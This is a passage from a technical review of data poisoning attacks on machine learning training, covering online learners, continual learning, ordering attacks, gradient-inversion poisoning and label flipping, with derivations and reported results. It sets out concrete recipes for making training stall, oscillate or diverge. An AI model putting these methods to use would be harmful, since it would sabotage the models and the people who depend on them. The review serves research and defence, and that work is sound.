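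Wang and Chaudhuri also found that the final model is easier to attack than the whole run, and that learners with fast decay are the easiest to attack. They conjecture that the outcome in both cases depends heavily on a few examples. But the first result follows partly from what the objectives measure. The average error over a run can't exceed its highest value, and an attacker who cares only about the final model can try to make the error peak at the end. For an attacker targeting the whole run, the average also includes the models from before the poison takes effect. Those models were already good, because the learner started from a classifier trained on separate clean data and had over 90% accuracy on a clean stream. The experiments therefore show how to undo learning in a linear model, which may differ from preventing it from the start.

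### Early sacrifice and quiet preparation

An attacker who knows the entire stream can work out the best positions in advance. Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who sees each example only as it arrives and is penalized for every alteration. This attacker must decide whether to accept a large penalty now for a later benefit.

In the synthetic task, a clustering program moves two centres towards each new data point, with the nearer one moving further. The data comes from clusters around −1 and 1, and the centres start at −2 and 2, so clean data draws them inwards. The attacker wants them at −3 and 3. The attacker's loss at each step is a penalty for altering the data plus ten times the squared distance of the centres from those targets, and future losses are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step.

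Without any attack, the total cost over 500 steps was 3,643. A greedy attacker, who minimises only the current step's cost, reduced it to 3,372. The learning rate was 0.01, so a single alteration moves the centres very little and seldom lowers the cost immediately by as much as it adds. An attacker who plans ahead reduced the total to 1,265. At every step, this attacker samples a possible future from the data seen so far, plans the next 100 alterations, makes the first one, then plans again. A policy trained by reinforcement learning did about as well, at 1,267. An attacker with full knowledge of the future data reached 1,256, less than 1% below the planning attacker's total.

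The planning attackers made large alterations early, then small ones to hold the centres in place. The same pattern appeared in real datasets. On several logistic regression tasks, the running total rose well above its level without an attack in the first 50 rounds, then fell much faster. When limited computing time cut the planning horizon from 80 steps to 20, the attacker behaved more like the greedy attacker.

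All these experiments steer the learner towards a target model. Zhang and colleagues do not test their other option, pushing the learner away from a good model. Their results are good evidence that early effort helps an attacker whose objective covers the whole training run, but they don't show much about how easily an attacker could stop learning altogether.

An attacker interested only in the end can also prepare for a long time, but has a reason to keep the preparation hidden. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, assume that the owner monitors accuracy during training and will stop if it drops. They therefore add a phase that keeps accuracy roughly normal while making the model vulnerable to one chosen batch. If $g$ is the gradient on that batch and $\beta$ the learning rate, the update changes the validation loss by roughly

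$$-\beta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(\theta)^{\top} g$$

Normally the two gradients point in similar directions, so the loss falls. The attacker moves the parameters slightly to a point where the gradients point in opposite directions, without letting the validation loss rise past a set limit beforehand.

In the experiment with the largest effect, an image classifier had 82.09% accuracy after 1,000 such updates, and one more update on an ordinary clean batch reduced it to 27.66%. The experiment simulated federated learning, in which many devices send gradients to a central server, and the attacker altered the gradients directly. When the attacker altered only the training images, the last batch reduced accuracy by about 3 to 12 percentage points, compared with 1 to 3 for a poisoned batch without preparation.

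Even the dramatic version is a weak attack when measured over the whole run, because nearly all of its 1,000 steps look normal. Pang and colleagues treat visible harm during training as a disadvantage for the attacker, but under a whole-run objective that harm is the attacker's goal.

### What a whole-run limit guarantees

The two objectives do have a mathematical connection, through the average of the iterates. Let $L$ be the clean loss on a fixed dataset, and suppose it is convex, meaning that its graph never falls below any of its tangents. This is true of linear models with squared, hinge or logistic loss. Let $\bar{w}$ be the average of the iterates $w_1, \dots, w_T$, and let $g$ be the slope of a tangent at $\bar{w}$. Then for every $t$

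$$L(w_t) \ge L(\bar{w}) + g^{\top}(w_t - \bar{w})$$

Averaging over all the steps removes the last term, because the deviations from an average add up to zero:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(w_t) \ge L(\bar{w})$$

The averaged model is therefore at least as good as the average iterate. An attacker cannot ruin it without raising the clean loss over the run, so limiting that loss also limits the harm to the averaged model. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest deploying an average for a similar reason, so that no single classifier depends on a few examples.

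The reverse inequality does not hold in general. If $w$ alternates between 1 and −1 while the right answer is 0, every iterate has a squared error of 1, but their average is exactly right. The original inequality also does not apply to the recorded loss, which can be lower than the clean loss when the attacker overwrites examples. Neural networks generally have non-convex losses, so averaging several good models may produce a bad one.

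The average loss is also a poor guide to the final iterate. If an attacker changes only the last label in a 100-step run of the learner that moves halfway to each label, the final squared error is 0.25, but the average over the run is 0.0025. If the attacker instead changes the first 90 labels and leaves the last ten clean, the average is 0.89, but ten halvings reduce the final squared error to about one millionth. Because no loss is negative, the final error can't exceed the total loss, but that bound is $T$ times the average and is seldom informative in a long run.

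### Learning that never ends

When a model keeps learning indefinitely, there may be no final iterate to attack. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, have the attacker maximise the long-run average

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta_t)\Big]$$

where $\ell_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's measure of harm. The attacker sees the current parameters, but each incoming example is open to poisoning only with a fixed probability $\epsilon$, so there is no budget to save for a better moment.

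Under mild conditions that Bose and colleagues assume, the parameters eventually settle into a stable distribution if the attack policy is fixed and the learning rate is constant. From then on, the expected harm of the latest model equals the long-run average, so the two objectives agree. For example, if a learner estimates an average by moving a little towards each new point, and the attacker always supplies a point at distance $r$ in the same direction, the estimate ends up off by $\epsilon r$ on average, however long training continues. An attacker who knew when someone would copy the model could still do better by changing policy shortly before then.

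Bandits are still a natural setting for studying harm summed over time. *Learning to Attack* (2026) corrupts the information a bandit receives before each choice, and measures the harm by cumulative regret, the total reward lost through bad choices. The attack spreads its $B$ interventions over the $T$ rounds, roughly $T/B$ apart. A corrupted input can cause a bad choice in the same round, even if it doesn't change what the bandit learns.

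A sum in the objective does not always make it a whole-run objective. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study models that learn a sequence of tasks without keeping the earlier data. At time $t$ their attacker maximises

$$\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_\tau}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t; z)\big] \;-\; \min_{\theta}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_\tau}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta; z)\big]$$

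This is the excess risk, which is how much the current model's loss on all tasks so far exceeds the lowest loss any single model could have. The sum runs over tasks, and every term uses the same model $\theta_t$ rather than earlier iterates, so it is a final-model objective that the attacker faces again at each task.

Hu and Duan study when a learner can still guarantee that its excess risk goes to zero. Their learner uses a penalty, designed by the defender, to discourage each new model from moving far from the previous one. They show that on some problems no such penalty can guarantee convergence if the attacker poisons a fixed share of all tasks and either shifts the data in a consistent direction or adds noise that grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks. They prove convergence, at least for linear regression and under further assumptions, if the attacker poisons only a fixed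 number of tasks or adds limited noise with no consistent direction.

These limits are easier to understand for a plain average, where every task has weight $1/T$. If the attacker shifts $K$ tasks by $b$ each, the estimate moves by $Kb/T$. With $b$ fixed, this shift goes to zero as $T$ grows if $K$ is also fixed, but not if $K$ is a fixed share of $T$. Noise of variance $M$ in $K$ tasks adds $KM/T^2$ to the estimate's variance, so if $K$ is proportional to $T$, the added error goes to zero only when $M$ grows more slowly than $T$. Because the weights are equal, the attacker's choice of tasks makes no difference.

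Defending against a few attacks of unlimited size still requires a filter, because $b$ could grow as fast as $T$. Hu and Duan compare each pair of consecutive updates after removing the influence of earlier tasks, and discard both if they differ too much. In their proof for linear regression with poisoned labels, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $K^2/T$. They also split two image datasets into 100 tasks each and poisoned ten at random. The filter detected every attack, including some on CIFAR-100 that hardly affected test accuracy. A rival method, which mixes stored clean examples from earlier tasks into training, worked better than a standard penalty against these occasional attacks, but worse when the attacker frequently added noise to tasks.

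In this theory, "convergence" refers to the excess risk, not the parameters. If the attacker shifts a fixed share of the tasks by the same amount, the parameters of a learner that averages all the tasks still settle, but at the wrong values.

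## How can corrupted data make training stall, oscillate or diverge?

To stop training from converging, poison has to interfere with the parameter updates, not just change the values at which the parameters settle. It can cancel the step that the clean examples would produce, make successive batches push the parameters in different directions, make every step overshoot by more than the last, or switch off the units that carry gradients through a network. An attacker who controls the order of the data may not need to corrupt it. Calculations below without a cited source are the author's own and follow from the update rule for gradient descent.

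### Cancelling the clean gradient

Suppose poisoned examples make up a share $a$ of a batch and have a mean gradient $g_p$, while the clean examples have a mean gradient $g_c$. The parameters stay where they are if

$$(1-a)\,g_c + a\,g_p = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g_p = -\frac{1-a}{a}\,g_c$$

To cancel the clean gradient when a fraction $a$ of the batch is poisoned, the average gradient of the poisoned examples must point in exactly the opposite direction to that of the clean examples and be $(1-a)/a$ times as large. If half the batch is poisoned, the two gradients must be equal in size. The poisoned gradient must be 9 times as large if 10% is poisoned, and 99 times as large if 1% is.

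The loss determines whether any example can have such a gradient. In a linear model with squared loss, an example's gradient is $2(\theta^\top x - y)\,x$, which grows without limit as the label moves away from the prediction. Take the model from the first section, with $x = 1$, a true label of 2 and a starting value of $\theta = 0$. Each clean example has a gradient of −4, so a single poisoned example in a batch of 100 needs a gradient of 396 to cancel the other 99, and a label of −198 provides it. The average label is then 0, which makes $\theta = 0$ the minimum of the recorded loss, so training has converged at its starting point and the model has learned nothing. Checking the range of the labels would expose the attack.

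Hinge and logistic loss limit the size of poisoned gradients more tightly. Their slope with respect to the model's score is never steeper than 1, so a false label produces a gradient no longer than the feature vector, however wrong the label is. But the poisoned gradient only has to be the required multiple of the mean clean gradient, which shrinks during training. Near the minimum, the gradients of individual clean examples are still sizeable but largely cancel out. Poison far too weak to stop the first steps can therefore halt training later, once the mean clean gradient has fallen to $a/(1-a)$ times the poisoned one. This harms the final model but allows a good deal of learning first.

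Random batches also disrupt the cancellation, so it holds only on average. If 1% of a large dataset is poison and each batch contains 100 examples, about 37% of batches contain no poison and 26% contain two or more poisoned examples. With the label of −198 and a learning rate of 0.1, a batch without poison moves $\theta$ from 0 to 0.4, and a batch with two poisoned examples moves it from 0 to −0.4. The parameter therefore jitters around its starting value.

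In a neural network, the attacker must also find an input that produces the desired gradient. Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2024) did this in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* by reconstructing data points from malicious gradients. They report that as little as 1% poisoned data reduced performance to chance level. Gradient clipping limits how much the attacker can scale up a malicious gradient.

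### Labels that pull batches in different directions

In linear regression with squared loss, the update for the batch at step $t$ can be written as

$$\theta^{(t)} = \big(I - \alpha H_t\big)\,\theta^{(t-1)} + \alpha\, b_t, \qquad H_t = \frac{2}{|\mathcal{B}^{(t)}|}\sum x x^\top, \qquad b_t = \frac{2}{|\mathcal{B}^{(t)}|}\sum y\,x$$

The curvature $H_t$ contains only features. Labels appear only in $b_t$, which helps to determine the point that the batch pulls towards. Now compare a clean run with a run that differs only in its labels. The gap $d_t$ between their parameters follows

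$$d_t = \big(I - \alpha H_t\big)\,d_{t-1} + \alpha\,\big(\tilde b_t - b_t\big)$$

If clean training shrinks disturbances, it also shrinks this gap. With one parameter and a shrinking factor $\rho$ between 0 and 1, false labels that push the parameter by at most $c$ per step cannot make the gap wider than $c/(1-\rho)$. Changing labels alone therefore cannot make a stable linear regression diverge.

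It can keep the parameters from settling, though. The table shows how three patterns of false labels affect the earlier learner, which moves halfway towards each label, when the true labels are 0. The results are for after the learner has entered a repeating cycle. Both losses are averages of the squared error just before each update.

| Labels | Values of $w$ | Recorded loss | Clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
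| Always 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, −1, repeated | ⅓, −⅓ | 1.78 | 0.11 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1, repeated | 0.2, 0.6, −0.2, −0.6 | 1.60 | 0.20 |

In the last row, the recorded loss alternates between 2.56 and 0.64 for as long as training continues. The optimal attack of Sosnin and colleagues also made the loss oscillate by changing only the labels of a linear regression. In the small example, conflicting labels do much less damage to the model than consistent ones, because the parameter only swings around the correct value. Conflicting labels are therefore the better choice for raising the recorded loss, but not for making the model useless.

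A smaller learning rate damps the swings. With alternating labels, their size is $(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$, which is a third at $\rho = 0.5$ but only 0.005 at $\rho = 0.99$. Shuffling does not damp them. If each label is 1 or −1 at random, the swings become irregular and larger, with a typical size of 0.58 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.07 at $\rho = 0.99$. At a very small learning rate, $w$ stays close to the correct value of 0 while the recorded loss stays close to 1, so the loss curve would look like that of a stalled run.

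### Features that make every step overshoot

An attacker who can change features can change the curvature $h$, and therefore how stable training is. Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \alpha h$. The distance shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires $\alpha h < 2$.

Take a linear regression with one parameter that uses all of its data at every step. Let the loss be half the squared error, so that $h$ is simply the mean of $x^2$. With ten points at $x = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the factor is 0.9 and training converges. If the attacker moves one point to $x = 15$, the mean of $x^2$ rises to 23.4 and the factor becomes

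$$1 - 0.1 \times 23.4 = -1.34$$

Each step now overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it on the other side. The error grows to 19 times its original size after ten steps and to more than two million times after fifty.

Training can diverge even when the moved point has a correct label. If the true relationship is $y = 2x$, a point at $x = 15$ with the label 30 fits it, so the minimum stays in the right place. The damage also sets in abruptly. Moving the point to about $x = 9.5$ makes training faster, because the factor is then close to 0 and one step nearly reaches the minimum. Divergence begins at about $x = 13.8$.

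Smaller batches lower this limit. If the learner updates on one example at a time, the nine clean points reduce the error to 39% of its size, and the moved point multiplies it by $1 - 0.1x^2$, so training diverges once $x$ exceeds about 6. Learners that already take large steps are also vulnerable. If 1% of the points are poison and the learner uses the full dataset at each step, the poisoned features must be about 44 times as large as the clean ones to cause divergence when $\alpha h = 0.1$ on clean data, but only about 10 times as large when $\alpha h = 1$.

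Limits on the features, such as the fixed range in the substitution threat model, restrict this attack. Hinge and logistic loss also restrict it because their slope is limited, so for given features no step can exceed a certain length. An extreme point can still make the parameters oscillate, but their error can't multiply at every step as it does under squared loss.

In a neural network, labels can affect stability too, because the curvature depends on the weights that the labels lead to. The smallest example is a network with two weights in a row, whose prediction for $x = 1$ is $uv$. With squared loss, every minimum satisfies $uv = \bar y$, where $\bar y$ is the average label, and the steepest curvature there is

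$$2(u^2 + v^2) \ge 4|\bar y|$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, training can settle only where the curvature is below 20, which requires $|\bar y|$ to be below 5. True labels of 2 meet this condition, but if an attacker raises the average label to 6, training can no longer settle at any minimum. The proof that labels cannot cause divergence in linear regression therefore does not extend to networks.

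### Units that stop learning

Clean steps gradually undo most disturbances, but a network can also enter a state that they cannot repair. Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Such a unit computes $z = w^\top x + b$ from its inputs and outputs $z$ if it is positive and 0 if it is not. By the chain rule, the gradient for its weights is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o}\cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0]\cdot x$$

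where $o$ is the unit's output and $\mathbf{1}[z>0]$ is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. If $z$ is negative for every training example, the gradient is always zero and the unit's weights stop changing. This is known as a dying ReLU. A unit deep in the network can recover if earlier layers change the inputs it receives, but its own gradient will not revive it. If every unit in a layer dies, no information about the input gets past that layer, and the layers before it receive no gradient.

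Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, tried to exploit this with three attacks on a fully connected network that classifies the handwritten digits of MNIST. The simplest attack only reorders the data. The attacker chooses examples one at a time from a pool of 5,000 to build a sequence that goes at the start of training. For every remaining candidate, the attacker restores the starting weights, trains on the sequence so far plus that candidate, and sums the weights in one chosen layer. The candidate that gives the lowest sum comes next. Low weights make negative values of $z$ more likely when a layer's inputs are positive or zero, as the outputs of an earlier ReLU layer always are. Building a sequence of 100 examples this way takes nearly half a million short training runs.

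Placing 100 chosen examples before the rest of the 60,000 reduced test accuracy after five epochs from 95.93% to 95.04%. Sequences of 20, 50 and 75 examples gave 95.39%, 95.67% and 95.27%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the 50-example sequence did less harm than the 20-example one, so chance may account for much of the difference. All the attacked networks kept improving after the first epoch.

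The two poisoning attacks did more damage. The attacker first puts a private copy of the network into a bad state, either with a 75-example sequence or by rearranging its weights so that the lowest ones line up across neighbouring layers. The attacker then computes the gradient for one digit in that state and uses gradient inversion to create synthetic images whose gradients point in the same direction. Privacy researchers developed gradient inversion to reconstruct training data from gradients. The victim starts from its own initial weights and shuffles the data, so the attacker controls only the added images.

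Li and colleagues trained ten networks, one for each digit, adding 200 synthetic images labelled as that digit and so enlarging the training set by 0.33%. When the images came from the reordering method, nine of the networks had an accuracy of about 86–88% after five epochs, compared with about 96% for clean training, while the images labelled 9 had almost no effect. When the images came from the weight-rearranging method, eight networks remained at around 87%, the one given images labelled 9 returned nearly to normal, and the one given images labelled 6 jumped to 94–95% in the last epoch. Adding 200 images for every digit, 2,000 in all, reduced accuracy only temporarily under both methods.

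These results also come from single runs, and they don't establish that dead units caused the damage. Li and colleagues report accuracy but not how many units became inactive, and they did not test a network with a different kind of unit. Another possible explanation is that the networks learned most of the task but failed on one digit. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the test set, so this would also lower accuracy by about ten percentage points. It would fit the sudden recoveries, and the fact that a much larger but balanced set of poison caused no lasting harm. Accuracy for each digit would help to settle the question.

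### Changing only the order

Reordering was an established attack by then. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, showed that an attacker could do severe damage without adding or changing any data. They explain the effect by expanding the result of one epoch with $N$ batches in powers of the learning rate:

$$\theta_{N+1} = \theta_1 - \alpha\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla \mathcal{L}_j(\theta_1) + \alpha^2\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k<j}\nabla^2\mathcal{L}_j(\theta_1)\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_k(\theta_1) + \dots$$

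Only the second sum depends on the order of the batches, because in it the curvature of each batch multiplies the gradients of the batches before it. This sum is proportional to the square of the learning rate. For the learner that moves halfway to each label, swapping a label of 1 with a following label of −1 changes the result by 0.5. With a tenth of the learning rate, the change is only 0.005.

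Their attacker sits somewhere in the system that delivers the data, such as the storage software or the code that draws random samples. In the black-box version, the attacker has no access to the model and has not seen the dataset beforehand. During the first epoch, the attacker lets the data through in its normal order, records it and trains a small surrogate model on it. From then on, the attacker ranks the data by the surrogate's loss, which takes less computation than calculating the second-order term. The attacker can deliver the data from low to high loss, from high to low, or in one of two patterns that alternate between the ends or halves of the ranking. Batch reordering moves whole batches, and batch reshuffling moves individual examples between batches.

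Shumailov and colleagues tested these attacks on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes), and on AG News, a set of news articles. The table gives the range across the four patterns, in per cent.

| Dataset | Test accuracy, normal order | Test accuracy, batches reordered | Test accuracy, examples reshuffled | Training accuracy, examples reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
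| CIFAR-10 | 90.5 | 78–80 | 26–31 | 17–23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6 | 51–54 | 18–31 | 96–100 |
| AG News | 90.9 | 90–92 | 57–89 | 94–99 |

Reshuffling did far more damage than reordering, which had no clear effect on models trained on the news articles. But only the reshuffled CIFAR-10 models failed on their own training data. On the other two datasets, the models reached high training accuracy but did badly on new examples. Shumailov and colleagues also found that a single epoch in an order chosen by the attacker could slow training or undo earlier progress. They use "availability" for the speed of training, and count stopping a model from learning its task as an attack on integrity.

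Part of the gap between training and test accuracy may come from batch normalisation, which the ResNet image models normally use. It rescales values by the average and spread of the current batch during training, but by running averages of these during testing. If an attacker fills batches with unusually similar examples, the batch values can differ considerably from the running averages. Mohtashami, Stich and Jaggi (2022), in *Characterizing & Finding Good Data Orderings for Fast Convergence*, suspected side effects of this kind and removed batch normalisation from a ResNet-18 before training it on CIFAR-10 with only one class in each batch. The network reached 73.46% accuracy when these batches came in random order, and 88.43% when an algorithm ordered them so that their gradients balanced out. Ordinary mixed batches gave about 92.7%. The experiment shows that very lopsided batches need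 not prevent learning, although it did not search for the worst order and the one-class runs used a lower learning rate.

Theory gives a more reassuring answer for simpler problems. Das, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2022), in *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization*, let an adversary with full knowledge of the problem choose a new order in every epoch. They assume that the overall loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, and that the learner takes small enough steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the squared distance from the solution after $K$ epochs on $n$ examples is at most

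$$e^{-K/5\kappa^2} + \frac{1}{nK^2} \;\;\text{(random order)}, \qquad e^{-K/5\kappa^2} + \frac{1}{K^2} \;\;\text{(worst order)}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the condition number, which is large when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. The bound holds on average for random orders and in every case for the adversary's. Training converges with either kind of order, so reordering can only slow it down in this setting. Once the exponential term is negligible, the worst order needs about $\sqrt{n}$ times as many epochs as a random order to guarantee the same accuracy, which is 100 times as many for 10,000 examples. Short runs on badly conditioned problems need a separate analysis because the exponential term is still large. *Incremental Gradient Descent with Small Epoch Counts is Surprisingly Slow* (2025) covers that case, with upper bounds for arbitrary orders and lower bounds for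 a learner that repeats one fixed order.

Neural networks fall outside the strongly convex case, and a later experiment suggests that the order of the training examples alone can stop one from learning anything. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 9,973, using 300,000 of the roughly 100 million possible pairs. With the examples reshuffled every epoch, the network memorised the training set but reached only 0.30% accuracy on other pairs. When the examples were sorted by their answers, its accuracy never rose above chance, even on the training set. LeDoux attributes this failure to the same second-order term, which in the sorted data keeps pushing the network towards a useless solution instead of averaging out.

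A simpler effect may contribute. The training set has about 30 examples for each answer, so a sorted batch of 256 covers only eight or nine neighbouring answers. The network can lower its loss on that batch by making those answers more probable for every input, and training on the next batch pushes it towards different answers. This conflict would be like the one in the regression with alternating labels, except that every label is correct.

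A network can learn without a new random order in each epoch. When LeDoux shuffled the examples once and repeated that order in every epoch, the network reached 99.5% accuracy on unseen pairs within 659 epochs. Repeating an order gave good results with each of six random seeds, but LeDoux ran the sorted order with only one seed.

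## Can a small share of poisoned data stop a neural network from learning?

Attacks that add poisoned data before training starts have usually harmed neural networks only modestly. In *Exploring the Limits of Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) report results for an earlier attack of their own, which they consider one of the most effective. With 3 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, it lowered test accuracy by 1.11 percentage points for a small convolutional network on MNIST and by 5.54 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

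The researchers also overwrote a network's parameters directly, which someone who controls only the data cannot do. Changing the MNIST network's parameters by half their overall size lowered its performance by 24.78 points. The data attack had changed them by 74% but lowered performance by only 1.11 points. Poisoning can therefore move the parameters far enough to reach much more damaging values, but this attack did not lead training to them.

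### How much poison a bad model requires

Lu and colleagues explain part of this gap with a threshold. They fix a target model with parameters $w$ and ask whether training could settle there. Let $r$ be the number of poisoned examples per clean example, and let $g_c(w)$ and $g_p(w)$ be the mean gradients of the clean and poisoned examples at the target. Training can rest at $w$ only if

$$g_c(w) + r\,g_p(w) = 0$$

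This is the cancellation condition from the previous section, applied at the model the attacker wants instead of at the starting point.

For logistic regression, the condition gives a minimum value of $r$. Let $m$ be the model's score in favour of an example's label, so that the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. The inner product of $w$ with that example's gradient is then

$$\frac{-m}{1+e^{m}}$$

This can be as large as one likes when the model is badly wrong, but it never falls below about −0.278. Each poisoned example can therefore offset at most 0.278 of the clean total, which means that

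$$r \;\ge\; \tau = \frac{w^\top g_c(w)}{0.278}$$

The numerator is the rate at which the clean loss would rise if all the parameters grew in proportion. It is large for a model that is confidently wrong. If a model scores every clean example at $m = -3$, the threshold is about 10, so the attacker needs about ten times as much poison as clean data. If it scores every example at $m = -0.1$, the threshold is 0.19. Both models have zero accuracy, but the attacker needs far less poison against the less confident one.

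The extreme case is a model that has learned nothing, with $w = 0$. It gives both classes a probability of one half, so the numerator is zero and the threshold disappears. Whether the attack works then depends on how large the attacker can make the poisoned features. If the labels are 1 and −1, the poison must offset the mean of the clean feature vectors, each multiplied by its label. At $r = 0.01$, this takes poisoned vectors 100 times as long as that mean and pointing in the opposite direction. Linear regression with squared loss has no threshold for any target, because one example's gradient has no upper limit.

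In a neural network the condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it covers only the last layer and the gradients of the earlier layers must also cancel. The constant also depends on the number of classes, rising from 0.278 for two to about 1.10 for ten. Lu and colleagues still report thresholds based on the two-class constant, which they found more predictive. Their target for ResNet-18 was 21.69 points less accurate than the clean network, and they report a threshold of 129 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones. The limit they prove is about a quarter of that, or 33 per 100.

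They then used the same condition to build an attack called Gradient Canceling. It keeps the labels of the poisoned examples fixed and adjusts their features by gradient descent until the combined gradient at the target is close to zero. The table shows how many points of accuracy ResNet-18 lost on CIFAR-10.

| Poisoned examples per 100 clean | Earlier attack | Gradient Canceling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.54 | 13.73 |
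| 10 | 6.28 | 16.40 |
| 100 | 17.21 | 18.33 |

The earlier attack was therefore weak partly because its poison was poorly optimised. But the network that lost 13.73 points of accuracy was still 81% accurate. Some of the newer attack's strength also came from inputs with values outside the range of the clean data. When Lu and colleagues restricted the poison for the MNIST network to that range, 3 poisoned examples per 100 reduced accuracy by 5.87 points instead of 9.55.

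The table also shows that poison below the threshold can do harm, because the threshold only rules out reaching one particular target. The argument for the threshold assumes that the dataset is fixed and that training ends where the gradient is zero. The threshold doesn't limit an attacker who wants to keep training from ever converging, because that attack doesn't need a target.

### Turning a harmful gradient into images

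Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi suspected that data poisoning looked weak because researchers had given poisoners too little access. They compared poisoning with gradient attacks, in which a participant in distributed training sends the server a false gradient and can compute a new one at every step. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that the two are equivalent in a convex setting. Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi gave a poisoner of neural networks the same opportunities as a gradient attacker.

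Their attacker sees the current weights at every step, knows the update rule, and adds new images to each batch. The attacker does not see the clean part of the batch, but has an auxiliary dataset drawn from the same distribution and uses it to estimate the clean gradient. From this estimate the attacker works out a harmful gradient, then searches for images that produce it:

1. Start with some candidate images and compute their mean gradient at the current weights.
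2. Measure how far this gradient is from the harmful one.
3. Adjust the pixels to reduce the mismatch.
4. Clip the pixels to the permitted range and repeat.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, while the network in the main experiment had 1.6 million parameters. Most gradients therefore have no image that would produce them, so the attacker has to approximate the gradient they want.

Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi tried three harmful gradients. Let $g_a$ be the mean gradient on the auxiliary data, $g_p$ the mean gradient on the poison, and $g$ the average of the two, weighted by the share of poison in the batch.

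- Gradient ascent makes $g$ point in the opposite direction to $g_a$, so that each step increases the loss.
- The orthogonal attack puts $g$ at right angles to $g_a$, so that a short step hardly changes the loss and training stalls.
- "Little is enough" sets $g_p = g_a - z\sigma$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of the clean gradients for each parameter, and $z$ is the number that shifts the combined gradient most.

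The gradient size required is an obstacle for the first two attacks. With 1% poison, the component of $g_p$ against $g_a$ must again be 99 times as long as $g_a$ to make the average orthogonal, and longer still for the loss to rise. "Little is enough" pushes every parameter upwards at every step instead of cancelling the clean gradient. Its term $-z\sigma$ has this effect whatever the clean gradient is, because standard deviations are never negative. Under plain averaging, a larger $z$ always shifts the average further, so the attack also favours very large gradients. These two properties may explain why it was the most destructive of the three in the main experiment.

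That experiment trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs. Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi chose the learning rate that worked best without poison, then ran every setting four times with different starting weights, starting images and data splits. They tested the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy from each run, which favours the learner. Without poison, the network reached only about 67% validation accuracy when trained with the Adam optimiser.

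When the attacker could send gradients directly, all three attacks kept accuracy at about 10%, the chance level for ten classes, even at 1% contamination. Poisoned images were less effective. With plain stochastic gradient descent and 1% poison, gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack slowed training slightly at most, but the "Little is enough" attack made three of the four runs diverge, even though every poisoned image was valid.

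Four runs are enough to show that such an attack can work, but too few to estimate its success rate precisely (a 95% confidence interval is 19% to 99%). In the version of the paper published in 2025, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi call the attack a "worst-case" availability attack.

With more poison, accuracy rose more slowly or collapsed sooner. Some of the networks learned for a while before the attack ruined them, and stopping training early limited the damage. In a smaller experiment, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi trained a network on XOR, a simple two-class task, then took one more training step on data that was 10% poison. The most damaging choice of poison brought accuracy close to that of a random guess.

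The main attack was strongest when pixels could take any value, weaker when each poisoned input had to be a valid image, and weakest when it also had to be very close to a real image. An attacker who needs the poison to look natural therefore has a much harder task.

The poison only slowed training when the convolutional network used the optimiser Adam, which rescales each parameter's updates. A defence that filters out unusual gradients also helped overall, although the "little is enough" attack sometimes got past it. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, were harder to attack than the convolutional network. Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi trained them with an Adam-type optimiser, and only large shares of poison made them useless. The best attack also differed between the two kinds of network. Gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack could ruin a transformer, while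 "little is enough" only slowed its training.

### Choosing new labels at every epoch

An attacker with similar access may need to change only the labels, not the features. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) attack logistic regression this way in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*. Their attacker sees all the data and the current parameters, controls a fixed share of the examples, and relabels those examples at every epoch.

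At each epoch, the attacker tries to make the poisoned gradient agree as little as possible with the honest one. Let $\Delta$ be the direction in which honest training would move the parameters. Each example $i$ that the attacker controls gets the score

$$s_i = \Delta^\top x_i$$

An example labeled 1 pushes the parameters in the direction of its features $x_i$, and an example labeled 0 pushes them in the opposite direction. The attacker therefore assigns the label 1 when $s_i$ is negative and 0 otherwise, so that every example they control pushes against honest training.

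El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi report that this label-flipping attack kept accuracy near chance when the attacker controlled less than 25% of the data and changed only some of those labels. The results grew more erratic once the attacker controlled more than about 10%. For the same number of flips, the attack worked better when the attacker controlled many examples and flipped few of them than when the attacker controlled few and flipped most, presumably because a larger pool offers better candidates for flipping.

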